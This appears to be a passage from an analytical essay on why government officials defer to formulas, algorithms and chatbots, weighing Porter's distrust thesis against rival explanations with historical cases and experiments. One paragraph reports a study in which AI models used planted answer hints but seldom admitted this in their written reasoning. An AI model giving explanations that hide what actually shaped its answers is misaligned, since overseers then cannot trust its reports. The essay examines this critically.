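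Rival agencies did more damage. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the job was to go to the Bureau if the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation, and to the Corps if it would bring more through flood control. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Under pressure from the government's budget office, the agencies then moved towards common methods and recruited academic economists to apply them. Livingstone's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* quotes Porter, who attributed this change to "bureaucratic conflict in a context of overwhelming public distrust".

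The Corps is Porter's best evidence, because it adopted strict methods after the attacks on it grew, while the agency and the country stayed the same. The comparison with the actuaries and the French engineers is looser, since they differed from the Corps in country, period and trade as well as in security. Britain's actuaries compare more closely with America's accountants. Like the actuaries, leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures mislead without an expert to interpret them. The accountants lost because regulators feared that investors would stop trusting company accounts.

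Hindsight is a problem for the whole argument. Nearly every office has critics, so a historian who starts from a strict rule can almost always find an attack that seems to explain it. A fair test would have to measure distrust of an office before it adopted the rule.

Some scholars also connect numbers with strength. The historian John Handel places Porter among writers who saw the authority of numbers growing with the power of the state. Numbers can be linked to both weakness and strength if a stronger group imposes a rule on a weaker one. Standardized tests strengthened school principals against teachers, and the statistical rules for drug trials strengthened regulators against doctors and drug companies.

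Discretion does not always serve the public better, either. Ravetz blamed Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely on a complacent, closed regulatory system that had failed even to create a database of affected cattle.

### Four rival explanations

An office may use a machine simply because it has too many files. Suppose staff time costs $40 an hour, reading a file takes 30 minutes, and checking a machine's recommendation takes 3. The machine then saves $18 per file. If it makes five more errors per hundred files than the staff did, the office saves $360 for each extra error, so it gains money as long as an error costs it less than that. A wrongly refused family may lose months of rent, but if such families seldom appeal, the office pays almost nothing. On this account, machines spread where there are many files and the people harmed by mistakes cannot easily complain, whether or not anyone distrusts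 the staff.

Studies that found statistical rules beating expert judgment give officials a good reason to adopt such rules, but accuracy alone doesn't determine whether people accept a tool. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people often abandoned a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In a 2018 follow-up, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The freedom to adjust a method makes it more attractive to users and also lets them steer its results.

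Agencies that expect lawsuits have reason to present choices as technical findings, because judges defer to such findings. This explanation works best in the United States, where businesses and campaign groups routinely challenge regulations in court. It applies less to the European immigration offices Boswell studied, which used research to support their standing and their arguments though no court asked them to.

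**Professional fashion.** *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors often checked whether an organisation had a system for controlling its work rather than whether the work was good, so organisations produced paperwork auditors could check. When an audit missed a failure, the usual remedy was more auditing. The historian Jerry Muller calls the wider habit "metric fixation". He says in a piece for Knowledge at Wharton that the managerial mentality behind it has grown under both Democratic and Republican administrations, with consultants supplying the measures.

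Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens explained in 1998 that commensuration, the turning of unlike things into one measure, lets people rank things they know nothing about. The library score does this by putting visits and need on a single scale. Some people refuse such comparisons. The Yavapai of Fort McDowell, Arizona, whom Espeland studied, would not put a price on the land that the planned Orme Dam would have flooded, because they regarded it as part of who they were. The government dropped the dam in 1981, though environmental objections also counted against it.

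These explanations predict different adopters, different supporters and different endings:

| Explanation | Who adopts machine judgment | Who accepts it | When acceptance ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust (Porter) | Officials under attack | People who trust the officials even less | When outsiders find that someone steered the rule, or the officials no longer need its protection |
| Caseload | Offices with many files and few staff | Staff short of time | When errors cost the office more than the time saved |
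| Accuracy | Offices that can check results | Anyone who has seen the record | When another method does better |
| Legal rules | Agencies that expect lawsuits | Judges | When courts reward something else |
| Fashion | Offices whose peers already use it | Managers, auditors and consultants | When the fashion changes, not after a single failure |

### Checking the predictions

Several cases fit Porter's account well:

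- Illinois took up Burgess's parole scores a few years after a scandal over officials selling parole.
- The federal parole board built its Salient Factor Score while critics were attacking its decisions as arbitrary.
- Edi Rama offered Albanians an AI procurement minister while the European Union was pressing Albania over corruption.
- Americans were readier to let AI set interest rates when they read that the other party's president had appointed the head of the Federal Reserve.
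- Pennsylvania's judges, who had the standing to rely on their own judgment, mostly ignored their sentencing tool.

In forecasting experiments reported in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their answers less accurate.

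Other cases fit a rival better:

- Mason City's school staff turned to ChatGPT because they had about three months and could not read every book.
- Douglas Costle presented the ozone limit as science because the Clean Air Act, as his agency read it, barred him from considering cost.
- Kentucky's judges changed their decisions after a statute recommended release, although most had already been using the risk levels.
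- Players in the Hamburg experiment chose an algorithm about equally often whether or not a biased person might divide their money.

Whether people accept a formula also depends on what it replaces. Pupils in England objected to exam grades set by a formula because it replaced their own teachers' predictions, which were higher. By Porter's reasoning, they should have welcomed a fixed rule, since they had little reason to trust the education department.

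Porter's account is weakest at explaining officials who used machines in secret. The DOGE staff who cancelled the humanities grants could overrule the agency's chairman without a machine's authority, so their caseload better explains why they used ChatGPT.

Porter's thesis does help explain what happened later. Government lawyers did not argue that ChatGPT had done the sorting until a judge was examining the decision and the officials had become the ones under attack. ICE likewise pointed to its edited risk score when it had to defend its detentions in court.

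West Midlands Police had a different reason not to mention a machine. The safety panel relied on the force for its professional knowledge, so a footnote crediting a chatbot would have weakened the force's advice. These cases suggest amending Porter's account to say that distrusted officials display the machine, while officials who are still trusted do better to hide it. The sample is too small to be sure of this, and it can't include cases where officials successfully hid their use of a machine.

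Some powerful officials don't need to make their decisions look objective. In *Our touching faith in numbers*, the historian Porter recalls how Donald Trump realised during the coronavirus pandemic that less testing would lower the recorded number of infections. Porter writes that Trump made no effort to hide this motive.

### What changes with chatbots

A fixed formula protects a weak official because it limits his discretion. Anyone with the same figures gets the same result, so he can change the answer only by changing the formula, which opponents can see. A chatbot does not limit its user's discretion in this way. If a chatbot approved a borderline benefits application on 70% of runs, two families with identical papers would have a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of getting different answers. Turning down the model's randomness removes most of that variation, but a family that words its letter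 differently may still get a different answer.

Human officials can be even less consistent. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. An office that replaced those two judges with a chatbot might well treat people more equally, but it would also be trusting whoever wrote the prompt.

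Chatbots can follow rules more strictly than judges do. *Judge AI* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to professional judges and law students. The experiment varied how strongly precedent favoured one side and how sympathetic the defendant was. Like the students, GPT-4o followed precedent and was little affected by sympathy, while the judges were more open to nonlegal considerations. According to *Silicon Formalism* (2026), other leading models behaved the same way as GPT-4o.

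*Judge AI* does not treat this as a clear win for the model, because judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad result, and that may be a strength. The paper suggests that AI judges may suit only cases in which rules apply mechanically and the public agrees that they should. In Porter's terms, the judges behaved like an elite, while the model behaved like a junior official who is not allowed to deviate from the rules.

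A model that applies a rule strictly under one prompt may not do so under another. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested whether models can judge if someone has broken a rule. Both the text of the rule and its purpose affected the answers, much as they affect people's. So did changes that should have made no difference, such as the wording of the background instructions and the labels on the answer scale. An official who controls those details has more influence over the result than one who has to apply a published formula.

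Unlike a formula, which gives no reasons beyond its own terms, a chatbot will give reasons for almost any answer on request, and they may not be the real ones. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the correct answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are old now, but the test shows why an explanation cannot by itself prove how a model reached its answer. A human expert's explanation may be false too, but the expert has a reputation to lose and a lawyer can cross-examine her.

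People may also accept a chatbot's advice without caring that a machine wrote it. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports experiments with 288 people, in which participants were more willing to act on an LLM's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they weren't told the source. When asked to guess the source, people did better than chance. Since the preference appeared without labels, the writing itself probably persuaded them, rather than a belief that machines are neutral.

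A chatbot's authority looks more like an imitation of expert opinion than mechanical objectivity. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* (2025), the writer Vauhini Vara, who examined OpenAI's approach to objectivity for *The Atlantic* with help from Daston and Galison, quoted their comparison of objectivity to an "improvised contraption soldered together out of mismatched parts". The description suits a chatbot's authority. People may assume that a chatbot is free of self-interest, like a formula, and able to explain its answers, like an expert. But it has neither the fixed rule that lets people check a formula nor the personal responsibility that makes an expert careful.

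Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists can make a similar mistake, an "illusion of objectivity" in which they suppose that an AI tool has no standpoint or represents every standpoint. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, offers a way to avoid it by comparing large models with earlier inventions for organising what other people know, such as print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than treating them as independent minds. On that view, a county that quotes a chatbot on its libraries has consulted a summary of other people's writing, shaped by a company's training and the county's own question, rather than an outside judge.

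A chatbot gives a distrusted official less protection than a formula unless the office fixes and publishes its prompts in advance, which gives it a rule written in ordinary language. Without such a rule, opponents can ask the chatbot the same question and publish a different answer. Officials under attack may therefore keep preferring formulas for public use and use chatbots privately to draft their reasons. The known cases are too few to test this, and Albania and Mason City both used chatbots openly.

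### Conditions that raise or lower deference

No single explanation accounts for all the cases, but they can be combined. Distrust helps to explain why an official displays a machine and why opponents might accept it, and caseload explains why staff use one that nobody will see. Legal rules decide whether following its advice is the safe choice. The evidence for each condition varies a good deal:

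| Condition | Effect on deference | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A law recommends following the output | Raises it | Fairly strong: bail decisions in Kentucky before and after the law, though the effect faded |
| People distrust the official whom the machine would replace | Raises it | Moderate: the interest-rate experiment and several historical cases, but no effect from mild bias in Hamburg |
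| The advice matches what the official already thinks | Raises it | Mixed: Dutch police officers showed it, but a later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not |
| The advice comes as fluent prose | Raises it | Limited: small experiments on legal advice and medical diagnosis |
| Staff have many files and little time | Raises it | Weak: individual cases, with no controlled comparison |
| Judges defer to technical findings | Raises agencies' use of technical reasons | Weak: legal argument and case histories |
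| Officials have secure professional standing | Lowers it | Moderate: Porter's history, the Pennsylvania interviews and forecasting experiments |
| People have watched the machine make mistakes | Lowers it | Moderate: laboratory experiments, with the exam grades as a less exact parallel |
| People hear that the machine favours their opponents | Lowers it | Moderate: one large experiment, in which a chatbot kept almost three-quarters of its influence |
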